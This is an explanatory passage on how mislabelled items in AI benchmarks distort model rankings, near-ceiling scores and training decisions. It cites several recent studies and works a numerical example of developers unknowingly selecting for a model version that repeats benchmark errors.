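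Real errors affect models less evenly. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) summarises work by Northcutt and colleagues (2021), who corrected two well-known image tests. The order of the models did not change on the full tests. But when the researchers increased the share of originally mislabelled images by 6 percentage points and used the corrected labels for scoring, a small model overtook a larger one. The larger models had learned to reproduce systematic mistakes in their training labels. A hardness filter also increases the share of faulty items, but it leaves the wrong labels in place.

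Corrections have changed rankings in language benchmarks too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a test of 16 systems that turn questions into database queries. After corrections, one system's score rose from 62% to 81% and another's fell from 56% to 52%. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that removing badly written multiple-choice questions moved some of ten models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number of questions at random did.

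Faulty drafts may also signal that a generator's other questions are less useful. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had six models write tests and found that tests with more invalid items were worse at separating strong models from weak ones, with a correlation of −0.62. But the correlation depends almost entirely on GPT-5 mini, whose tests had the fewest invalid items and the best separation. Among the other five models it is about −0.15, so the link is unproven.

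Whether errors matter depends on which models people want to compare. A benchmark that has the wrong answer for 5% of its questions can still reliably show that a model scoring 90% is better than one scoring 60%, but it is a poor guide to which of two leading models is better when their scores are one percentage point apart.

Scores near 100% are even harder to interpret. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. To score 97%, a model must match at least 40% of the wrong answers. Above 95%, a higher score therefore partly measures how often a model repeats the benchmark's mistakes.

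Small errors also matter when developers use a benchmark to guide training, because they often compare versions of a model that differ by less than a point. Suppose 5% of the benchmark's answers are wrong. One version answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and gives the benchmark's wrong answer on 10% of the faulty ones. Another answers 89.5% of the sound questions correctly and gives the benchmark's wrong answer on 30% of the faulty ones. The first scores 86.0% and the second 86.5%, so the developers keep the worse version. If they repeat this choice many times, they may gradually select for versions that reproduce the benchmark's errors.

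The errors can do more direct harm if the items become training data. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) warns that later benchmarks copy wrong labels from earlier ones, and that some of these labels end up in the data used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The audit used the pattern of models' answers to flag suspicious items, and 81% of these were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. A project that can't recheck every item could use such a method to choose which ones people read first.
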